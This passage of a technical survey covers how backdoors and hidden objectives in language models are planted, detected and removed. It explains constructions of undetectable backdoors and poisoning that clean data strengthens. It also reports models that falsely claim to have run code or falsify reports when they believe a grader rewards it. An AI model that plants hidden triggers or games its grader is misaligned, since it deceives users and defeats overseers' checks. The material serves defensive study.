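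Comparing a retrained model with its base can also reveal differences unrelated to the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their retrained models with the base and found that the models sometimes invented facts about themselves, wandered off topic and, in one case, used a sexual term in an unrelated answer. The researchers regarded these as normal side effects of narrow fine-tuning, but an auditor who did not know what they had planted would have had to investigate each one.

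### Planted flaws and flaws that arise by themselves

A common objection to all these tests is that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Model diffing gives this objection some support because the method relies on fine-tuning having concentrated the behaviour in a few directions. A flaw that developed gradually over months of varied training might be spread much more widely. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own game. Three teams won by finding a small set of documents that explained the planted flaw, but such documents may not exist for a real model.

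However, the researchers trained most of these models to conceal their flaws, and a natural flaw may not be concealed at all. The agent also succeeded in about a fifth of its runs on the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, even though these had no explanatory documents to recover. It is unclear whether natural flaws would be harder to find than the trained ones.

Kane and colleagues also tested two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. An earlier, large-scale search for prompts had found Qwen making these false claims, but had not found it angrily attacking users or recommending hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both the attacks and the drug recommendations. These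 are only two cases, and the researchers knew about both in advance, but they show that a method developed on planted flaws can work on natural ones.

The objective in Anthropic's game also has a natural counterpart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model had come to care about what its grader rewards. From each stage they made two copies. They trained one on documents stating that the grader prefers one style of code, f, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained the second copy on the reverse. The measure is

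grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

For example, if the copies use the style in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points. Using an opposing authority matters because a model that simply follows its developers' preferences would produce a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow during training, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The effect extended beyond coding style. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise or falsified a report depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Nobody had planted this tendency, and there was no set of documents in the original training data for an auditor to find.

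But a positive gap alone is not enough to identify a model that cheats, so an auditor needs to compare it with the gap in an earlier stage of training or in a comparable model. An unmodified open model, gpt-oss-120b, already had an average gap of 33 points on one coding style, and this rose to 86 in a version trained to exploit its graders. Højmark and colleagues also started with the hypothesis that the model was seeking reward, whereas Anthropic's four teams had to discover this for themselves.

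## Backdoors that no efficient test can tell from noise

The methods so far all look for traces of a flaw, such as a trigger the model recites, an odd direction in the weights or a pattern in the runs that deviate. Under some conditions, an attacker can use cryptography to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The proofs of this cover only particular kinds of model and attacker, so the engineers with the coding model need to know whether the proofs apply to their case.

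### Sequences that only look random

Suppose two people each write down a long series of heads and tails. The first tosses a fair coin. The second has a secret 128-bit key k and a public function F, and writes "heads" for entry i if the first bit of F(k, i) is 1 and "tails" otherwise. Anyone with the key can quickly compute the millionth entry in the second series. If F is a pseudorandom function, no feasible amount of computation on the earlier entries lets someone without the key do better than guess.

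To make this precise, cryptographers consider a test A that reads a record x and outputs 1 or 0. Two sources P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[A(x) = 1, x from P] − Pr[A(x) = 1, x from Q]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is a security parameter, such as the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The term negl(n) stands for a function that shrinks faster than 1 over any power of n. A function is pseudorandom if no efficient test can distinguish it from a truly random function, even when the test chooses the inputs.

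The second person can avoid detection only because computing time is limited. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible records of 200 tosses but only 2¹²⁸ keys, so the chance that a fair coin's record matches some key is at most 2⁻⁷². Someone who could try every key would therefore expose the second person after 200 tosses, but at a trillion keys per second that would take about 10¹⁹ years.

If a keyed backdoor used such a rule to pick 3% of prompts, no efficient way of splitting the engineers' records would reveal it, and neither would compression.

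### Finding a trigger by forging a signature

That rule hides the pattern but not the misbehaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can hide both. In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm wants to sell approvals by telling customers which tiny change to make to their application, such as altering the last digits of the amount. The bank can test the model as much as it likes.

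The first proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. The backdoored model contains the clean model and a signature check. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and changes the clean model's answer only if the signature is valid.

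The clean and backdoored models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. If an auditor had an efficient method for finding such an input, a forger could build a model around somebody else's public key, run the method on it and read a valid signature from the result. So if nobody can forge signatures efficiently, no such method exists. The argument applies to any classifier and requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

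The auditor cannot find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even by reading the weights. But the auditor may see from the weights that the model contains a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The auditor might therefore find strong evidence of a backdoor without being able to activate it.

Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, the usual training method. The backdoor would then survive fine-tuning, although a customer might become suspicious when fine-tuning has no effect.

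### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The second proof covers an investigator who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to models trained on random Fourier features, which have a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The training software draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the same procedure on the prescribed data, except that they draw the random numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction in it. Adding a small secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer.

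Detecting the backdoor would require telling the two distributions apart. This is the continuous learning with errors problem, which asks whether a list of pairs (y, z) contains pure noise or follows the rule

z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, γ a scaling factor and e a small random error. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe that this is infeasible even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar proof for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

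This guarantee is strong, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it requires a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula. The guarantee doesn't cover language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who has the original and altered versions of one input can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version, but without the hardness reduction the guarantee depends on.

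The theorem also does not show that the key gives the attacker an advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's own. Many classifiers have this weakness even when nobody has tampered with them.

### Extending the result to larger networks

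*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any design, provided that the developer obfuscates them before release. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, scrambles the circuit using indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts it back into a network. With this method, if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which one the developer scrambled.

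The proof compares three networks. The first is clean. The second adds a check that expands part of the input with a public function and compares the result with a stored random string. The function expands 128 bits to 256, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all 256-bit strings. The stored string is almost certainly not one the function can produce, so the check can never succeed. The first two networks then behave identically, and obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.

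In the third network, the attacker produced the stored string by expanding a secret 128-bit key, so the key activates the backdoor. Telling this network from the second would require telling a pseudorandom string from a random one. So no efficient test can distinguish the clean network from the backdoored one.

For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide the key in an ordinary-looking prompt, and Kalavasis and colleagues assume one exists. The larger limitation is that the clean models must be obfuscated too. Companies that publish model weights do not normally do this, so an obfuscated model would stand out even if nobody could tell whether it had a backdoor. Known obfuscation methods are also far too slow for practical use.

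Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result, without obfuscation, for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker chooses the random matrix together with a secret vector z. Adding z to any input barely changes the output, so two very different images can produce nearly the same output.

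In this case, even a tester with unlimited computing time could hardly tell a clean model from a backdoored one. Any test's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so heavy compression leaves almost nothing to detect. This is possible because clean models of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The two kinds of model then differ mainly in what their makers know, which an investigator cannot learn from the weights.

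| Backdoor | Models covered | What the investigator can see | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random, fixed weights | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network obfuscated before release | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
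| Secret vector (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a random, fixed first layer and limits on the rest | All weights | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems to stop others from finding such inputs |

These assumptions could turn out to be false. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptography and that nobody expected them to. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. Lattice problems underlie much post-quantum cryptography, so the announcement gives no reason to doubt the white-box theorems. The signature argument is even less vulnerable, because an attacker can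 use almost any secure signature scheme.

### When a defender can recognise the trigger

An investigator who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
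2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases look exactly alike.

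With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/d. In a class of simple functions, a function's values on other inputs largely determine its value at x*, so a single altered value looks out of place. In a class that contains every possible lookup table, any value could be genuine.

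The defender wins by labelling a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learning a new function from the sample and checking what it predicts for the input in question. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs will probably contain none that the attacker altered. The defender repeats this many times, and if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger.

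In this game the defender already has the suspicious input, so rarer backdoors are easier to catch, even though they are harder to find by sampling. But the VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would probably cover only backdoors that affect fewer than one input in billions.

The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size.

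Defending against backdoors is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a million reaches any given endpoint 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs such a deep endpoint in either the clean or the backdoored tree, so the defender can flag any input that reaches one. This requires running the tree only once, without sampling other inputs.

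The defence for decision trees, like the activation-based detectors described earlier, examines how the model reaches its answer. But checking each component separately may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read of a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. Simplifying the formula exposes the backdoor.

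### Hidden objectives without an attacker

Christiano and colleagues studied this game because of the analogy, described earlier, between a backdoor and a model that behaves differently once training is over. The analogy fails because the trigger in the game is random. If a hidden objective arises in training, the situations that activate it depend on the model's design and the training data, and nothing makes them random.

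This weakens the defence based on learning a new function. If ordinary training produced the hidden objective, training a new function on the model's answers might reproduce it. A defence that recognises how the model detects the end of training would be more likely to still work in this case, but Christiano and colleagues had few examples of such defences.

The impossibility result for circuits doesn't settle the question either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, though trained networks are hard enough to understand without it. Developers can also examine the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot. In the circuit proof, a defender with the key that the attacker used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger. The training record might help developers in a similar way, but nobody has proved this.

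### Hidden patterns in sampled text

Cryptography can also hide a pattern in the sampling of a model's outputs. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) designed a watermark that lets a company recognise text from its own model. Their scheme starts with ordinary random sampling. Once the text contains enough randomness, the scheme uses that text and a secret key to compute pseudorandom numbers for the later choices. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether they match the text.

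Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even if the tester chooses the prompts. The watermark therefore cannot noticeably reduce the quality of the text. The chance of wrongly flagging text written without the key is negligible. The watermark works only if the text is unpredictable enough, which Christ and colleagues measure by its code length under the model. A token with a probability of 97% adds only 0.04 bits, so it takes about 23 such tokens to get one bit. A completely predictable answer cannot carry a watermark, because any change to it would be visible.

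If the coding model's provider used this scheme, a line with a 3% probability would still appear in about 3% of runs, so the watermark would not make insecure code more common. But someone who knew the key, the earlier text and the model's probabilities could predict many of those runs. To everyone else, the variation would look like ordinary sampling noise. The watermark is in the sampling software rather than the weights, so an investigator can remove it by running the weights with their own random numbers.

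### Why ordinary backdoors are easier to find

The practical detectors in earlier sections work only when a model reproduces its poisoned examples, reacts to fragments or approximate versions of the trigger, or has conspicuous changes in its weights. The attackers in these proofs avoid the mistakes and compromises that produce these signs.

Most known backdoors in language models have some of these weaknesses because the attackers used poisoned data. An attacker who adds a few hundred documents to a training set does not control the random numbers or the final weights, so they cannot use the constructions above. Goldwasser and colleagues expected poisoning to leave detectable traces.

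Kaneko (2026) proves a more exact limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, using only examples labelled according to that rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could then learn the rule by running the same training process. If the rule is too hard for any efficient process to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way either.

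Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

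| Secret rule | Attacker's model, new inputs | Attacker's model, training inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.48–0.51 |

The models trained on the hard rule memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. On new lists, they produced the attacker's output for 8% to 30% of triggers, depending on the model, and about equally often for non-triggers. A failed attempt to plant a keyed backdoor can therefore cause erratic behaviour that even the attacker cannot control. An investigator would find no trigger because the model never learned one, although the poisoned examples might still set off the behaviour.

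Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which the engineers lack. In another experiment, an existing trigger search, given the attacker's desired output, supplied the examples. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to be present. The defender could learn the rule with at most 10,000 examples when it involved up to eight strings, but usually failed when it involved ten. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, choose the random numbers, or optimise the training inputs using the secret key.

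### What a visible deviation rules out

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor must almost never activate on normal inputs, because the backdoored model would otherwise be measurably less accurate than the clean one. If the engineers get insecure code in 3% of runs on their own prompts, a backdoor of this kind is not the cause, since a clean version of the same model would produce it about as often.

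The engineers should therefore look for another explanation of the 3%. The model could still have a keyed backdoor as well as an ordinary fault, and the insecure code would be no evidence either way about the backdoor.

The exception is when someone with the key can get text into the model's input, for example through a web page or a customer's support request. The engineers can test for this by replaying the exact inputs that led to insecure code. A valid signature remains valid, so those inputs should produce insecure code every time, or at least in far more than 3% of runs. The engineers could then remove one passage at a time to find the one that triggers the insecure code. They would not need to know the key or create a new trigger.

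Replaying inputs would also distinguish sampling noise from a backdoor triggered by a pseudorandom 3% of prompts, since each prompt would give the same result every time. But the engineers could not easily distinguish this backdoor from ordinary sensitivity to wording. An attacker would have little reason to use it, since it causes visible failures that a signature check would avoid.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

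A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. If the trigger is a tiny change and the correct answer varies smoothly with the input, the averaging cancels the trigger's effect. But an attacker who knows how much the defender alters the copies can use a larger change as the trigger.

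Another option is to make the developer prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers the customer supplied. This would block an attack that tampers only with the randomness, but it is expensive and does not help if the customer relies on the developer to design the training.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not there were any. Their method builds on an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

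P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )

For example, with n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 20, the program adds 37 and 20 to get 57, subtracts 20 from 45 to get 25, and adds the results to get 82. All three steps are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to find out which inputs cause errors.

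The same idea works against a backdoor because the attacker cannot predict which inputs the model will receive. Averaging over nearby inputs lacks this protection, since an attacker who wants a wrong answer for one input can corrupt the model's answers on all the nearby inputs too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model on inputs that each look like a random draw from the normal distribution, where a model with good average accuracy is usually right, and then combine the answers. The result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

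The proofs make no assumptions about the model that the customer could not check, but they require the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure. One method works when the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Another produces an entire clean model for certain yes-or-no functions, including those that depend on only a few variables. Writing a database function has no known structure of this kind, so the engineers cannot replace the task with several random coding tasks and calculate the right program from the results.

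## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

If a scan of the weights flags the engineers' coding model, the probability that the model has a backdoor depends on the scanner's error rates and on how common backdoors are among similar models. If backdoors are rare, most flags will be false alarms, even if the scanner is fairly good.

### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule combines a test result with the prior, which is the probability of a backdoor before the test:

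odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

The edited-neuron detector in *Lazare, veni foras* flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9.4. If 1% of similar models contain such an edit, then out of 10,000 models, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited ones and 960 of the 9,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model contains an edit would therefore be about 9%. If 10% of similar models contained such an edit, that probability would be about 51%.

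The table gives the same calculation for four tests, with a prior of 1%. The last column uses the highest false positive rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

| Test | Flawed models flagged | Clean models flagged | Probability after a flag | With the highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited-neuron detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 9% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra reading Bulut's summary of weight changes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 28% | 16% |
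| GPT-6 Astra inspecting the whole model | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 43% | 12% |
| Scanner for memorised triggers | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 4% |

Although none of the 13 clean models was flagged, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence), so the 100% figure is unreliable. At that rate, if the test detects 88% of affected models and 1% of all models are affected, a flag has only about a 4% chance of being correct. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Even then, the chance that a flag is correct could be as low as 47%.

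Nobody knows the true prior. The engineers should assign a higher prior to an altered copy from an anonymous account than to a release from the original developer. They should choose it before they see the result, and should not count the insecure code twice, once in the prior and again as new evidence.

A false positive rate also applies only to clean models like those tested. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the method wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models when their training settings differed from those of the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. Bulut tried to make some clean models harder to distinguish from backdoored ones by training them on answers that contained the same kind of suspicious web address, but only where the task asked for it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 5 of 640. However, the word that revealed the backdoor appeared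 in only 2 of 736 summaries of such models, so this mostly tested the summaries.

### When a second test adds little

The engineers can multiply the likelihood ratios of two tests only if the tests make their mistakes independently. For flags A and B, the correct ratio is

P(A and B | backdoor) / P(A and B | clean) = [P(A | backdoor) / P(A | clean)] × [P(B | A, backdoor) / P(B | A, clean)]

If every model that sets off A also sets off B, the last fraction is 1 and the second flag adds nothing.

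The edited-neuron detector uses five features, all designed to detect an unusual neuron in the last layer. Their individual likelihood ratios range from 1.8 to 8.0. Multiplying them gives about 1,000, which would raise a prior of 1% to 91%, but the detector that combines them has a ratio of only 9.4. The comparison is slightly unfair because the detector can flag a model without all five features agreeing, and agreement among all five would be stronger evidence. But a test on 31 clean models could not establish a ratio near 1,000.

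A clean model with one large, harmless neuron could set off several of these features at once, but it would be much less likely to write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears. After a weight scan, a controlled comparison on fresh prompts therefore adds more evidence than a second scan would.

### Ranking the evidence

An anomaly score is the weakest evidence because harmless fine-tuning, a planted trigger and a hidden objective can all produce one. It only lowers the probability that the model is an ordinary copy of its reference.

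A condition that raises the deviation rate on fresh prompts is better evidence. This result rules out pure sampling randomness, and also sensitivity to wording if the new prompts differ enough from the old ones. If the engineers reproduce it on their own machine, it also rules out a fault in the original serving system. A training side effect, a planted trigger and a hidden objective all remain possible.

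Stronger evidence is a reconstructed trigger that works on held-out prompts in the suspect model but not in a reference model. This shows that a specific input changes the suspect model's behaviour, so a general tendency to write bad code is no longer enough to explain the deviations. It does not identify the string that an attacker planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models, and that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A reconstructed trigger also does not show that anyone planted a backdoor, since training can create a trigger by accident.

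If removing an internal component stops the behaviour, that is stronger evidence about the mechanism. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with triggers that switch English text to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They counted a feature as a cause only if removing it reduced the language switch or activating it produced the switch without the trigger.

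A feature can detect a trigger almost perfectly and still have little effect on what the model does. In one layer, the best French and German features detected triggers equally well, with an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no missed triggers and no false alarms. Activating features made the model continue up to 95% of ordinary prompts in French, but no more than 7% in German. Removing them reduced the rate of language switching by 38 percentage points for French and 2 for German.

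If removing the component stops the behaviour and the model otherwise still works, the component is not just a by-product. Before removing anything, Antoun and colleagues checked that passing the activations through the autoencoder did not itself disable the trigger. The engineers could also remove random components of the same size for comparison. But an accidental habit also has internal causes, so this evidence cannot distinguish it from a backdoor.

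Engineers can tell a hidden objective or backdoor from noise by finding the training data or reward that caused the behaviour. OpenAI could explain why its models kept mentioning goblins because it had the reward scores. The most convincing test is to retrain without the suspected data or reward and see whether the behaviour disappears. Even if it does, poisoned examples may have entered the data by accident, so the engineers also need to know who added them and why.

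This ranking is about causes inside the model. To tell a hidden objective from a reflex, the engineers need a different kind of test, one that changes what a deviation would achieve.

| Explanation | Test that best separates it | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness | Freeze every input, repeat the run, and check suspected conditions on a fresh batch | The rate stays steady and no condition replicates |
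| Serving fault | Run the same weights on another system | The deviations disappear |
| Sensitivity to wording | Make the same edit in many unrelated prompts | The edit matters in only a few |
| Training side effect | Retrain without the suspected data or reward | The habit disappears, and the records show an innocent origin |
| Planted trigger | Add and remove the candidate on held-out prompts, in the suspect and a reference model | Only the suspect responds, and the records show that someone planted it |
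| Keyed backdoor | Replay the exact inputs, removing one passage at a time | One passage works every time, but altered versions of it fail |
| Hidden objective | Change the consequences of a deviation and keep the suspected trigger words the same | The rate follows the consequences |

### Acting before the cause is clear

The engineers don't have to settle the cause before they act. Let p be the probability of a backdoor, C the cost of replacing the model, and L the loss they expect if they keep a model that has one. Replacing it is worthwhile if

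p · L > C

It can be sensible to replace a model that is probably clean. If the chance of a hidden objective or backdoor is 9%, replacing the model is worthwhile when the loss from keeping a compromised one would be more than about 11 times the cost of replacement.

Some precautions are easy enough to take at once. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends keeping credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach, logging its commands and network calls, and requiring approval for consequential actions. The engineers can also have a program reject any database function that lacks the input check, which works regardless of why the model left it out. They should keep an untouched copy of the model, because further training may destroy the evidence.

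They should then check where the model came from. A cryptographic signature can show who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but the signer may have released an unsafe model. If the supplier names a base model, the engineers can compare the supplied model with it and look for the few large changes that direct editing leaves. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that attackers can reach coding agents through poisoned datasets or models, so the engineers need to check the origin of both.

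A team with a trusted earlier checkpoint can retrain from it using data they have checked. This discards anything that entered the weights after that checkpoint, but it does not help if the pretraining data was already poisoned. Fine-tuning the suspect model on good examples is even less reliable, because it starts from the suspect weights instead of replacing them.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a dummy one

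*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, June 2026) describes how a defender might remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The researchers noticed that different triggers for the same misbehaviour change a model's activations in similar ways. They therefore plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors share a mechanism, this training should weaken both.

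Their main tests used backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a sentence pattern, and the dummy trigger was "BadMagic". The researchers first trained the model to comply after "BadMagic", then to refuse the same kind of request even with "BadMagic" present, using 200 triggered examples at each stage.

In nine models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the unknown trigger's success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left the rate at 24–88% on the three Llama models. The Llama and Qwen models remained about as useful as before, but the Mistral models' average usefulness scores fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

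The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor makes the model do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against a backdoor designed to resist it.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others that cause different behaviours. They studied six models with up to eight backdoors each, which switched the language, changed the sentiment or letter case, or produced a fixed sentence. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured whether the others still worked.

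In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on ordinary text without triggers suppressed none of the backdoors, so forgetting from further training does not explain the result. The effect also occurred between backdoors learned in pretraining and those learned in later training. But the fixed-sentence backdoors, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others.

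The removal of one backdoor carried over to another when it changed the activations in much the same way as removing the other directly. This similarity helps explain the result, but a defender cannot measure it for an unknown backdoor because the calculation requires the backdoor's trigger. All the triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such sequences.

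With both methods, a defender can confirm that the dummy trigger no longer works, but the unknown trigger may still work, as the fixed-sentence backdoors did. The engineers could improve their chances by choosing a dummy trigger that makes the model write insecure code, the misbehaviour they already know about, though neither paper tested this.

### Clean data can strengthen a weak poison

Mixing suspicious training data with clean data can strengthen its effect instead of weakening it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the model answered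 Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

Longer training does not explain the change. The model still gave no German answers when it was trained on the same poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture.

A likely explanation is that the poisoned data always combine the number task with the name Michael, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which has no effect on ordinary conversations. The clean data show the same task without German, leaving the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

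L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant a represents the resistance to linking the trait to the task, and c the resistance to linking it to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 76%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close match is not evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why one model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

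The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating a grader, under an instruction that asked for cheating. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the figure rose to 15.7%, but it was 4.5% under an ordinary instruction. Replacing the normal answers with mathematics problems removed the increase, and replacing them with general instruction data reduced it.

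An auditor who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly clear it. If the engineers retrain their coding model, they should test the model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that include any name, template or instruction found in only one source. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing these features before mixing, but have not tested this. Their language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

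### Reporting a negative result

If the tests find nothing, the engineers should report what they tested and how likely each test was to detect a flaw. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports "CLEAN" whenever it finds no qualifying evidence. "Nothing found" would be more accurate, especially since the scanner skips one phase if it has no reference weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so passing ordinary evaluations is even weaker evidence.

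How much a negative scan lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on what share of plausible backdoors the scanner can detect. Suppose the prior probability is 1% and the scanner detects 88% of backdoors triggered by fixed phrases. If all plausible backdoors are of that kind, a negative result lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If half of them are instead triggered by topics or secret keys, which the scanner cannot detect, the probability falls only to about 0.6%.

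The wording of a verdict can also mislead, because "no decision" from one inspector can be stronger evidence that a model is clean than "clean" from another. In *Lazare, veni foras*, GPT-6 Astra almost never reached a decision when it inspected clean models, so its "no decision" lowers the probability of an edit from a prior of 1% to about 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 called many edited models clean, so its "clean" lowers the probability only to about 0.4%.

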